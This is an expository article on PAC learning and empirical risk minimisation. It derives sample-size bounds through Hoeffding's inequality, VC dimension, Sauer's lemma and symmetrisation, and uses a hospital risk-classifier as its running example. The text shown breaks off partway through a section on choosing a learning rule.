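# Learning guarantees from PAC learning and empirical risk minimisation, and how far they extend to hierarchies of domains

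## Stating the guarantee that is wanted

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for studying programs that learn from examples. It defines precisely what it means for a program trained on a limited number of labelled examples to do well on new ones, and it lets people work out how many examples that takes. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it is still a standard framework in learning theory. Its basic method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses from a set of candidate rules, fixed in advance, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

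The classical theory assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same source. In practice there are often many sources, arranged in a hierarchy, and the classical guarantee extends to some of these arrangements but not others. Anyone who needs or has to judge such a guarantee should first know exactly what it covers.

### The terms

A hypothetical hospital wants a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to flag patients at risk of getting worse within two days of admission. For each past patient, it has recorded ten yes-or-no findings (such as fever, age over seventy and low blood pressure) and whether the patient got worse in that time. The ten findings are the *input*, x, and the outcome, 1 or 0, is the *label*, y. An input with its label is an *example*, and the m examples the hospital uses for learning make up the *sample*, S.

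The *domain*, D, is a probability distribution over examples, which describes how often each combination of findings and outcome occurs among the hospital's patients. D is unknown, and the theory assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from it and that it stays the same throughout. A sample of a hundred patients from a single outbreak would violate the independence assumption, because each record would provide information about the others.

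A *hypothesis* is a rule h that turns an input into a label, and the *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of rules that the hospital agrees, before looking at the data, to consider. Suppose the doctors choose checklists because they want rules they can read. A checklist requires, forbids or ignores each finding, and flags every patient who fits. With ten findings, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 checklists. Adding a rule that flags nobody brings the class to 59,050.

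The *risk* of a rule is its error rate on the whole domain, and the *empirical risk* is its error rate on the sample:

R_D(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, for an example (x, y) drawn from D

R_S(h) = (number of examples in S with h(x) ≠ y) / m

A checklist that misjudges 15 of 500 past patients has an empirical risk of 3%. Its risk is the probability that it misjudges a new patient from the same domain, which the hospital cannot compute. ERM outputs a member of H with the lowest empirical risk R_S(h). Livni (2021), in *The PAC Model*, calls ERM a meta-algorithm because it specifies what to find but not how to find it.

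If the hospital picks a single checklist before anyone sees the records, the checklist's empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The empirical risk of the rule ERM returns tends to be too low, because the hospital chose that rule from 59,050 for its score on these particular patients, and part of that score is probably luck. The theory of ERM is mainly about how large that part can be.

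### The guarantee in words and in symbols

In words: given enough examples, the algorithm will probably (with probability at least 1 − δ) output a rule that is approximately correct (its risk is within ε of the target). In the simplest version some rule in the class makes no errors at all on the domain, and the target is zero. The field calls this the *realizable* case. Write A(S) for the rule that an algorithm A outputs on the sample S. The class H is PAC learnable if there exist an algorithm A and a function m_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every realizable domain D and every m ≥ m_H(ε, δ),

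Pr[ R_D(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the m examples in S. The smallest function that works is the *sample complexity* of the class.

The guarantee fixes the algorithm and the function m_H before the domain, so m_H(0.05, 0.01) is one number that has to serve for every domain. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues make this independence from the distribution an explicit condition. They illustrate it with a learner that must work out, from classified examples, which men count as being of "medium build". The unknown concept is a rectangle, formed by a range of weights and a range of heights. They prove that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that makes 480 men, whatever the mix of heights and weights in the population.

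The guarantee is weaker if the domain is fixed before the sample size is chosen. Some sample size would then be enough for each domain, but it could differ between domains, and a hospital that does not know its domain could not look it up. The sample size can also be allowed to depend on the target rule. Blumer and colleagues consider the class of all convex polygons in the plane, for which no single sample size is enough. Learning becomes possible if the sample size may grow with the number of edges of the target polygon. This result is useful, but a person who does not know how many edges to expect cannot use it to decide when to stop collecting data.

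The guarantee includes both ε and δ because the sample is finite and random. ε allows for rare cases. A drug reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will be missing from a sample of 500 about 95% of the time, and no algorithm can learn about it from a sample that doesn't contain it. δ allows for an unlucky draw. If one patient in twenty gets worse, a sample of 50 contains no such patient about 8% of the time, and the rule that flags nobody then has an empirical risk of zero but a true risk of 5%.

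Confidence is easier to increase than accuracy. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard argument. If an algorithm succeeds with probability 0.9, the probability that three runs on fresh samples all fail is 0.001. The user can then test the three results on a small further sample and keep the best, with a slight loss of accuracy.

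Neither ε nor δ bounds the error for an individual patient. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee can hold even if the classifier is wrong about every patient in a ward that takes 5% of the hospital's admissions.

Few hospitals could claim the realizable case. Livni lists reasons why it is a strong assumption: people make mistakes when they label data, some cases are untypical, and a user may prefer a simple rule to an exact one. In the *agnostic* version the domain may be anything, and the target becomes the best rule in the class:

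Pr[ R_D(A(S)) ≤ min R_D(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with the minimum over all h in H.

The *excess risk* is the risk of the output minus that minimum. If the best checklist misjudges 8% of patients and the algorithm's choice misjudges 10%, the excess risk is 2 percentage points, and an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.03 holds. It would also hold if the figures were 40% and 42%. If a fair coin toss decided which patients got worse, every checklist would have a risk of one half and an excess risk of zero, so the guarantee would hold even though the hospital had learned nothing. An agnostic guarantee therefore ensures low risk only if the class contains a checklist with low risk.

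A *proper* learner must output a member of H, as ERM does, while an *improper* learner may output any predictor but is still compared with the best in H. This freedom can make the search easier. Suppose the hospital widens its class to pairs of checklists and flags anyone who fits either one. Servedio describes a fast learner for such rules that outputs a long list of small either-or conditions, all of which must hold. Every pair of checklists can be rewritten as such a list, so no accuracy is lost, but doctors who wanted a pair of checklists to read would not get one.

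### Enough data and enough time

The statistical half of the theory is older than its name. Bernoulli's theorem shows that the relative frequency of one event approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, judged from a single sample. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. If the event is "checklist h misjudges the patient", its relative frequency is the empirical risk and its probability is the risk. If the two are close for all checklists at once, a property called *uniform convergence*, then the checklist with the lowest empirical risk has close to the lowest risk of any checklist in the class.

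Relative frequencies in a sample may not be close to the probabilities for every event in a class at once. Suppose points fall evenly on a line segment and the events are all its open subsets. Whatever the sample, a union of tiny intervals around the sampled points has a relative frequency of 1 and a probability close to 0. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a sufficient condition for success that does not mention the distribution, and derived from it a sample size that depends only on the class, ε and the allowed chance of failure. They also gave a necessary and sufficient condition, which does depend on the distribution. It requires the average logarithm of the number of different ways the class can divide a random sample to grow more slowly than the sample size. The first condition is therefore the one that can be used when the distribution is unknown.

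Valiant's contribution was to count steps as well as examples. *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) defines a class of concepts as learnable if an algorithm finds a good approximation to any member, under any distribution, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The original definition differs in detail from today's. It used a single parameter, h, and set both ε and δ to 1/h. The learner received positive examples and in some cases could also question an oracle, such as a human expert. Its errors had to be one-sided. In a hospital, this would mean no false alarms and only a small share of missed patients. Blumer and colleagues later combined the two lines of work, asking first whether enough data exists and only then whether a computer can use it.

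The two questions can have very different answers. In the realizable case the hospital can find a checklist that fits its records without trying them all. It starts with one that requires every finding to be both present and absent, and so flags nobody. For each past patient who got worse, it removes the requirements that this patient did not meet. This never removes a requirement of the true checklist, so the result flags all the patients in the records who got worse and none who stayed well. With 300 findings there would be more than 10¹⁴⁰ checklists, but this method would take only 600 checks per record.

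A single mislabelled patient can ruin the checklist by removing a demand that belongs there. In the agnostic case, finding a near-best checklist looks far harder. Servedio reports that an efficient method would also give an efficient way to learn rules built from many alternative checklists, and nobody has found one. The difficulty is starker for the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate (polynomial) size. A moderate number of examples is enough to learn this class if we can search by brute force for a circuit that fits them all, but Valiant uses cryptography to argue that an efficient search may be impossible. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an attacker who sees many messages with their encryptions cannot work out how to imitate it. An algorithm that could learn every easily computed function would break every such cipher.

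A sample-size bound is a statement about data. It holds for any rule that minimises the empirical risk, so a user whose software only approximates the minimum has to account for the difference separately.

### What a single domain leaves out

These guarantees apply only to new patients from the same domain. Servedio illustrates the limit with an animal that learns in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. Valiant accepted this limit openly. He required teacher and learner to agree on nearly all natural inputs and considered their treatment of unnatural ones irrelevant. The hospital may face a similar change of domain at a sister hospital across the country, or in its own emergency ward after a change in admission policy.

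In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained on five-digit addition can fit all its data and still fail on six-digit numbers. In their view, what the classical theory calls generalisation is closer to interpolation, and reasoning requires a learner to give correct answers on kinds of input it has never seen.

Some structure has to connect the data in hand to the data to come, and the word "hierarchy" covers at least four such structures.

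- **A tree of groups.** The patients of one hospital divide into wards, and each ward into diagnoses, and the aim is a low error rate in every group at every level.
- **Domains drawn from a population.** Each hospital is itself a random draw from a distribution over hospitals, called a meta-distribution, and the aim is to do well at a hospital that supplied no data.
- **Tasks built from subtasks.** A hard task breaks down into easier ones that a learner can master separately, which Valiant already thought might be the only way to teach complicated concepts.
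- **Regions revealed level by level.** In the setting of Yang and colleagues there are no probabilities at all: the learner sees every correct label in a finite set of inputs, then in a larger set, and must at some level become right about all inputs, including those not yet revealed.

These structures call for different mathematics. In a population of hospitals, for example, a million records from three hospitals may be less useful for learning about a new hospital than a thousand records from each of fifty, because the number of domains, n, limits what a learner can infer about the next one. For regions revealed level by level, the guarantee depends heavily on whether the learner must choose a level before knowing the hierarchy, just as a PAC learner must choose a sample size before knowing the domain.

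### What to settle before calculating

The class is chosen before the data are seen. ERM picks its rule from this class, and an agnostic guarantee compares that rule's error with the lowest error achievable in the class. A richer class may contain a better rule but generally needs more examples. Its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way, governs how many.

A guarantee of "error at most 5%" is different from one of "at most 5 points worse than the best checklist", though the two can look alike in a report on a classifier. With several groups or hospitals, the comparison can be with the best single rule for all of them together or with the best rule for each.

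Stating the guarantee requires specifying whether the error rate should be low on average over one domain, in every group, at a new hospital, or on every possible input. Each of these guarantees needs its own argument because, for example, a low average error rate proves little about the error rate in a small ward.

The last point to settle, and the easiest to forget, is who or what chooses the data met later. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Machine Learning*, give prognosis from large archives of independently collected patient records as a typical case for the statistical theory, since the process that generates the records does not react to the learner. They contrast this with spam filtering, where senders try to mislead the filter. The invented hospital falls between these cases. Its patients are not trying to fool the classifier, but once nurses act on the flags, some flagged patients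 will no longer get worse, and the domain from which the hospital drew its sample will have changed.

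## Computing how much data empirical risk minimisation needs

If tomorrow's patients come from the same domain as the records, the hospital can calculate how many records are enough for it to trust ERM. For a finite class such as the checklists, the calculation takes two standard inequalities and a few lines of algebra, while infinite classes need more work. The number has to be large enough for every domain, so it is often much larger than a particular hospital needs.

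### One rule, fixed in advance

A doctor proposes a single checklist before anyone has looked at the records. Each record is then an independent trial that the checklist gets right or wrong, and the empirical risk R_S(h) is the average of m such trials. *Hoeffding's inequality*, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its true value:

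Pr[ |R_S(h) − R_D(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The law of large numbers also guarantees that the two rates converge, but, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out, it gives no figure for the gap at any finite sample size. Hoeffding's inequality does. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 738 records. With that many, the checklist's error rate on the records is within 5 percentage points of its true error rate, with probability at least 95%. A long checklist needs no more records than a short one, provided the doctor fixed it before seeing the data.

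### A rule chosen after seeing the data

ERM breaks that condition because it uses the records to choose the rule. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz give an extreme example, a rule that stores the whole sample, repeats the recorded label for any input it has seen, and outputs 0 for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero on every sample, but if half of all inputs have the label 1 and no input ever comes up twice, its true risk is one half. Livni explains that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies because it needs m independent trials, and once the rule depends on all the records, its mistakes on them are not independent.

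The same thing can happen without memorising. Suppose that fair coin tosses decide which patients get worse, that the hospital has 20 records, and that its class contains a million rules, each of which guesses at random. Any one rule has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of fitting all 20 records, but the chance that at least one of the million does is about 61%. If one does, ERM outputs a rule with an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of one half.

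The repair is to bound the chance that *any* rule in the class strays. The *union bound* is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Each rule strays by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²), so with |H| rules in the class

Pr[ some h in H has |R_S(h) − R_D(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²). With that many examples, the hospital can pick any rule in the class, for any reason, and with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate of its error rate is within ε of the true rate. Livni notes that this guarantee is stronger than learning requires, since it also covers the rules the learner doesn't choose.

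### From close estimates to a low excess risk

Suppose now that the sample is large enough for every empirical risk in the class to be within ε/2 of the true risk. Let h_S be the rule that ERM outputs and h any other rule in the class. Then

R_D(h_S) ≤ R_S(h_S) + ε/2, because the estimate for h_S is good,

R_S(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ R_S(h) + ε/2, because ERM chose h_S over h,

R_S(h) + ε/2 ≤ R_D(h) + ε, because the estimate for h is good.

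If h is the best rule in the class, the excess risk of h_S is at most ε. Putting ε/2 in place of ε in the union bound multiplies the sample size by four, which gives the agnostic guarantee for ERM over a finite class:

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

The same three lines apply when the software finds only an approximate minimum. If the software stops at a rule whose empirical risk is η above the lowest, the second line gains a term η and the excess risk is at most ε + η.

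For a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000,000) ≈ 17.504, and the formula gives 14,004 examples. For the hospital's 59,050 checklists, it gives about 11,740. This class is about seventeen times smaller but needs only 16% fewer examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the class size.

The formula can also show how accurate the estimates are for a given number of records. With 500 records and the 59,050 checklists, every checklist's empirical risk is within about 12 percentage points of its true risk, with 95% probability. If ERM returns a checklist that misjudges 15 of the 500 patients, or 3%, the hospital can conclude that the checklist's true error rate is at most about 15%. The bound on excess risk is about 24 points, which is probably too weak to be useful.

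If some rule in the class makes no errors at all, the hospital can do much better. A rule with risk above ε judges one random record correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm). ERM outputs a rule that fits every record, so it can fail only if at least one of these bad rules has survived. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most |H| exp(−εm), and so the realizable guarantee needs only

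m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million hypotheses and the same ε and δ, this is 337 examples.

The agnostic case needs 14,004 records, against 337 in the realizable case, because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. In the realizable case, a rule with a 5% error rate makes its first mistake after 20 records on average, so the number of records needed grows like 1/ε. In the agnostic case, even the best rule may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates that it can only estimate. For a rule that is wrong about half the time, the measured error rate typically varies by 2.5 percentage points between samples of 400 records. Halving that variation takes four times as many records, so the number needed grows like 1/ε². If the hospital wants ε = 0.025, the realizable figure doubles to 673 and the agnostic one rises to about 56,000.

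An error rate near 1%, measured on 400 records, varies by only about half a percentage point. Blumer and colleagues point out that Vapnik's bounds on the relative size of such deviations use this to give smaller sample sizes when the best rule makes few mistakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David extend the agnostic formula to losses between a and b, which multiplies the sample size by (b − a)². A hospital that counts a missed patient as ten times worse than a false alarm has losses between 0 and 10, so it needs a hundred times as many examples for the same ε, although an ε of 0.05 is then much stricter relative to the range of losses. Livni's notes use 8 where the formula above has 2, which would raise the sample size from 14,004 to about 56,000. The larger constant is valid but unnecessary, since the proof in the notes supports the smaller one.

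### Infinite classes

Suppose the hospital replaces the checklist with a temperature cut-off θ and flags every patient above it. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, so the union bound sums infinitely many terms and gives no useful bound.

The finite formulas can still be used because a computer stores θ in 64 bits, which allows at most 2⁶⁴ cut-offs. A rule with p adjustable numbers gives a class of at most 2^(64p) members. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick and recommend it for rough estimates. However, the estimate depends on how the machine represents numbers, and changing from 64 bits to 32 would nearly halve it.

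The union bound is wasteful because it counts cut-offs of 38.01 and 38.02 degrees as two separate risks, although they make exactly the same mistakes unless some patient's temperature falls between them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis took a more informative approach and counted the different ways in which a class can label a sample. Their *growth function* is the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any m inputs. For cut-offs it is m + 1, so on 100 patients the infinitely many cut-offs produce at most 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable labelings.

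A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, so its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Some examples show how to find it:

- **Cut-offs have VC dimension 1.** The hospital can flag or spare any one patient by moving θ. With two patients, it can't flag the cooler one and spare the warmer one.
- **Intervals have VC dimension 2.** A rule that flags temperatures within a range can pick out any subset of two patients. With three, it can't flag the coolest and the warmest without the one in the middle.
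- **Halfplanes have VC dimension 3.** The inputs are points in a plane, and the rule flags everything on one side of a line. A line can separate any subset of the corners of a triangle from the rest. With four points, either one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, and no line can isolate it, or the four form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. (If three or more points lie on one line, the argument for intervals applies.)

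Blumer and colleagues list the VC dimensions of several other classes. *Halfspaces*, which extend halfplanes to n dimensions, have VC dimension n + 1, and n-dimensional boxes with sides parallel to the axes have 2n. Unions of up to s intervals have 2s, so the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension of the hospital's checklists is between 10 and 15. Shattering k inputs takes at least 2^k rules, and there are only 59,050 checklists, fewer than 2¹⁶, so they can't shatter 16 inputs. The lower limit comes from a construction in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues. It uses ten patients who each have all the findings except one, with a different finding missing for each patient. A checklist flags any chosen subset of them by requiring exactly the findings that the other patients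 lack.

### Counting labelings with Sauer's lemma

Once a class fails to shatter any set of d + 1 inputs, the number of labelings it can produce falls far below 2^m. The exact limit has the name Sauer's lemma, after the mathematician Norbert Sauer, though several people found it independently. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

labelings on m inputs, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For d = 3 and m = 100 the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. The number of conceivable labelings is 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

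The proof removes one input at a time. With the hundredth patient removed, each labeling of the other 99 extends to that patient in either one way or both ways. The number of labelings of all 100 is therefore the number of different labelings of the 99, plus the number of those that extend in both ways.

The class has VC dimension at most 3 on the 99 patients, so by the lemma for 99 inputs it gives them at most 161,800 labelings. The labelings that extend to the hundredth patient in both ways can't shatter three of the 99 patients, because the class would then shatter those three together with the hundredth. These labelings therefore have VC dimension at most 2, and there are at most 4,951 of them. Adding the two bounds gives at most 166,751 labelings of all 100 patients, and the same step works for any m and d.

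Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly looser version, in which the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or stays below m^(d+1) + 1. For d = 3 and m = 100, that allows about 100 million labelings. This bound is enough for most purposes because it still grows only like a power of m. In the union bound, the number of labelings multiplies a probability that shrinks exponentially in m, so the product tends to zero as m grows.

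### A second sample that nobody draws

The count of labellings can't yet replace |H|, because a rule's true risk depends on inputs outside the sample. Two cut-offs may label all the hospital's records identically and still have different true risks, so the hospital can't pick one rule to stand for each labelling and apply the union bound to those rules.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed the obstacle by introducing a second, imaginary sample, a method now called *symmetrisation*. Blumer and colleagues present the argument for the realizable case as follows.

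1. Suppose that some rule with risk above ε fits all m examples. Imagine drawing m more. The rule should misjudge more than εm of the new ones on average, and if m is at least 2/ε it misjudges at least εm/2 of them with probability above one half. The probability of the bad outcome is therefore less than twice the probability that some rule makes no mistakes on one sample and at least εm/2 on the other. This last event depends only on 2m inputs.
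2. All 2m examples come independently from the same domain, so drawing them together and then splitting them at random into two halves changes nothing. Fix one labelling that makes k mistakes on the 2m examples. The chance that all k mistakes fall in the second half is at most 2^(−k).
3. The class produces at most Π(2m) labelings on 2m inputs, where Π is the growth function. The union bound over these labelings, with k at least εm/2, gives

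Pr[ some rule fits all m examples and has risk above ε ] ≤ 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

The agnostic version compares the error rates on the two halves in the same way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis obtained

Pr[ some h in H has |R_S(h) − R_D(h)| > ε ] ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−ε²m/8)

for m ≥ 2/ε². When the class consists of cut-offs, uniform convergence reduces to a much older result, Glivenko's theorem of the 1930s, that the observed distribution of a quantity such as temperature approaches the true one everywhere at once.

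### A worked example: halfspaces in ten dimensions

The hospital now takes ten measurements of each patient, such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and flags the patient if the total exceeds a cut-off. Each such rule is a halfspace in ten dimensions, so d = 11. If some halfspace separates the two kinds of patient perfectly, Blumer and colleagues guarantee that any halfspace that fits all the records will do, once

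m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the first term is 426 and the second is 14,120, so the hospital needs 14,120 records. It doesn't matter how the hospital finds the halfspace. Blumer and colleagues mention linear programming and the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake.

The logarithms in this formula have base 2. Using natural logarithms by mistake gives 9,787 examples, almost a third fewer than the formula requires. Blumer and colleagues chose the constant 13 so that the formula would be valid for every ε up to 1, which makes it larger than necessary for small ε. Solving the inequality at the end of the symmetrisation argument numerically for m, with d = 11 and their simplified form (em/d)^d of Sauer's count, gives about 5,200.

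Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, improved the argument itself. Nobody actually draws the second sample, so it costs nothing to make it larger than the first. Their formula is

m ≥ [ 2d ln(6/ε) + ln(2/δ) ] / ( ε(1 − √ε) ),

which gives 2,809 records. In this example their imaginary sample is about eleven times the size of the real one.

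The agnostic figures are far larger than the realizable ones. The table compares the two for halfspaces in ten dimensions with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Method | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Counting halfspaces stored in 64-bit numbers | 9,820 | about 393,000 |
| Formula of Blumer and colleagues | 14,120 | |
| Same proof, solved by computer | about 5,200 | |
| Formula of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | 2,809 | |
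| 1971 bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis | | about 2,000,000 |

Each figure in a column is a valid answer to the same question, so the hospital may use the smallest. Crude counting gives a sample size five times smaller than the 1971 bound does, which is perhaps surprising. The VC dimension has a clearer advantage in large problems. Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no findings, and the rule adds up points for each. Blumer and colleagues report that there are at most 2^(n²) such rules for n findings, so counting gives a sample size that grows with n², while the VC dimension is at most n + 1. In the realizable case with 300 findings, counting gives about 1.25 million records, and the formula of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues gives about 74,300.

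### What no learner can avoid

The sample sizes so far are sufficient, and a better proof might lower them, but not indefinitely. The classical *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in full, places no restriction on the true rule. For any learning algorithm and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a domain on which some rule makes no errors but the algorithm's output has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

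The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, so a sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen. For any unseen input, the 2^(2m) possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the algorithm outputs the same rule for both and is wrong on that input for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which gives a risk of at least 1/4. So for some labelling, the risk averaged over samples is at least 1/4. Since risk never exceeds 1, the risk for that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

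With ten yes-or-no findings there are 1,024 possible inputs, so the theorem applies to a hospital that has 500 records and no idea what sort of rule to look for. With 30 findings, it applies to any such hospital with fewer than about 537 million records. A hospital can avoid this limit by using prior knowledge to restrict the class, but the restricted class may not contain a good rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the risk of ERM's output into the *approximation error*, the lowest risk in the class, and the *estimation error*, the excess over that minimum. More data reduces only the estimation error.

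The same argument works inside a restricted class. If the class shatters a set of 2m inputs, it contains every labelling of them, and m examples are too few. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues sharpened this by making most of the shattered inputs rare. Of d shattered inputs, one gets probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε. A learner with (d − 1)/(32ε) examples draws rare inputs only (d − 1)/4 times on average, so it probably sees fewer than half of them. In that case, it errs on average on half of the rare inputs it hasn't seen, and its expected risk is at least 2ε. So for d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, however much computing time it has and whatever kind of rule it outputs.

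Blumer and colleagues also show that the confidence requirement alone makes at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples necessary. For halfspaces in ten dimensions and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 57, the larger of their two lower bounds. The true requirement in the realizable case therefore lies between 57 and 2,809. The lower bounds were proved with little attempt to find good constants, so the gap probably comes more from the proofs than from learning itself.

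As ε shrinks, the lower bounds grow like d/ε and the upper bounds like (d/ε) ln(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues cite a result that the extra logarithm is unavoidable if the guarantee must cover every method that outputs a rule in the class that fits the data, because for some classes an unlucky choice among those rules needs that many examples. Learners other than ERM can avoid the extra logarithm.

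### The fundamental theorem and its fine print

The upper and lower bounds fit together into what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For binary classification, under a technical condition on the class, the following are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence, with a sample size that works for every domain.
- Every ERM rule for H meets the agnostic PAC guarantee.
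- H is PAC learnable in the agnostic case.
- H is PAC learnable in the realizable case.

Each statement implies the next, and the last implies the first. Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence by Sauer's lemma and symmetrisation. Uniform convergence implies that ERM learns the class, by the three-line argument, so the class is agnostically learnable. It is then also learnable in the realizable case, which is a special case of the agnostic one. Finally, a class that is learnable in the realizable case must have finite VC dimension, because a class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, and the no-free-lunch argument then shows that it is not learnable.

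Blumer and colleagues stress that the theorem leaves only two possibilities in the realizable case. Either the number of examples needed grows no faster than (1/ε) log(1/(εδ)), up to a constant that depends on the class, or no single sample size works. Letting the learner output a rule from outside the class does not make an unlearnable class learnable. However, the equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence is specific to classification. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that some more general learning problems are learnable without uniform convergence.

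The technical condition concerns *measurability*. On an infinite set of inputs, probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable. The symmetrisation argument uses the probability that some rule in the class goes wrong, but this probability may not be defined when the class is uncountable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that the quantities they needed were measurable. Blumer and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly, called the classes that satisfy it *well behaved*, and gave an example of what happens without it.

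In their example the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the true label is always 0. The numbers also have a second order, in which only countably many numbers come before any given one. The existence of this order depends on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. Each rule in the class gives the label 1 to everything from some point onwards in the second order. The rules are nested inside one another, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the learner outputs the rule that gives the label 1 to everything beyond all the sampled numbers in the second order. This rule fits the sample perfectly but is wrong about everything except a countable set, which has probability zero, so its risk is 1 for every sample size.

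Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, found that earlier proofs of the agnostic theorem often relied on measurability assumptions without stating them. They gave a proof that states these assumptions and showed that they hold for a broad family of hypothesis classes, including neural networks with the usual activation functions, so a user with an ordinary class can safely ignore them.

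### Misreading the bound

Correctly applied formulas can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the data or the class don't fit the assumptions. One common mistake is to use a test set more than once. The hospital puts aside 738 records, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the estimate for one classifier chosen without looking at them. If the hospital tries 100 classifiers on these records and keeps the best, it is running ERM on the test set with a class of 100 rules. For the guarantee to cover all 100 estimates at once, it needs 1,659 records. More generally, guarantees with an explicit failure probability extend to K procedures at once, typically with an extra term in log K (van der Laan, 2026, *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*).

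The hospital needs more records if each new classifier depends on earlier test results. The union bound then has to cover both the classifiers it built and those it would have built if the results had been different. Suppose the hospital runs ten rounds and learns from each only whether the new classifier beat the old one. There are two possible second classifiers, four possible third ones, and so on, which makes 1,023 in all and requires 2,124 records. If the hospital sees the exact scores, there are many more possibilities. If nobody has kept track of what people saw and when, a fresh test set may be the only safe option.

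The same problem is harder to spot when the class is chosen after seeing the data. Suppose the hospital has 300 findings on each patient, uses the records to pick the ten findings that seem most useful, and then runs ERM over the 59,050 checklists that use them. It might report that about 11,740 records are enough. But a different sample would have led it to ten different findings, so the class it really searched contains every checklist built from any ten of the 300. ERM over that class needs about 45,200 records. In the extreme case, someone writes down the memorising rule after seeing the sample, treats it as a class of one, and concludes that 738 records guarantee an error rate below 5%, when the true rate is one half.

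When examples are dependent, m can overstate how much data there is. If the hospital's 14,000 records were ten identical copies of 1,400, ERM would pick the same rule as it would from the 1,400 alone, because the copies don't change any empirical risk. For a million hypotheses, the guaranteed bound on excess risk would be about 16 points, not the 5 that the formula gives with m = 14,000. In practice, ten admissions of the same patient are usually similar but not identical, so the effective number of examples lies somewhere between 1,400 and 14,000. The formulas can't determine where, so the cautious choice is to set m to the number of patients.

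## Choosing a learning rule

The sample sizes so far hold for every method that minimises the empirical risk (ERM). A hospital that can't collect more records might still get a better classifier from the ones it has by changing the learning rule. With two labels, the possible improvement is limited. In the realizable case, ERM needs at most about log(1/ε) times as much data as the best method, and in the agnostic worst case it needs only a constant factor more. With very many labels, ERM can fail to learn a class that another method learns easily.

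### How a bad rule survives

Suppose the hospital gives each patient one of 1,001 diagnosis codes and believes that exactly one code means the patient will get worse. The class contains one rule per code, which flags every patient with that code. The class has VC dimension 1, because no rule flags two patients with different codes. Suppose also that the dangerous code never occurs at this hospital and the other 1,000 are equally common. Then every patient in the records stayed well, and a rule fits the records whenever its code is missing from them.

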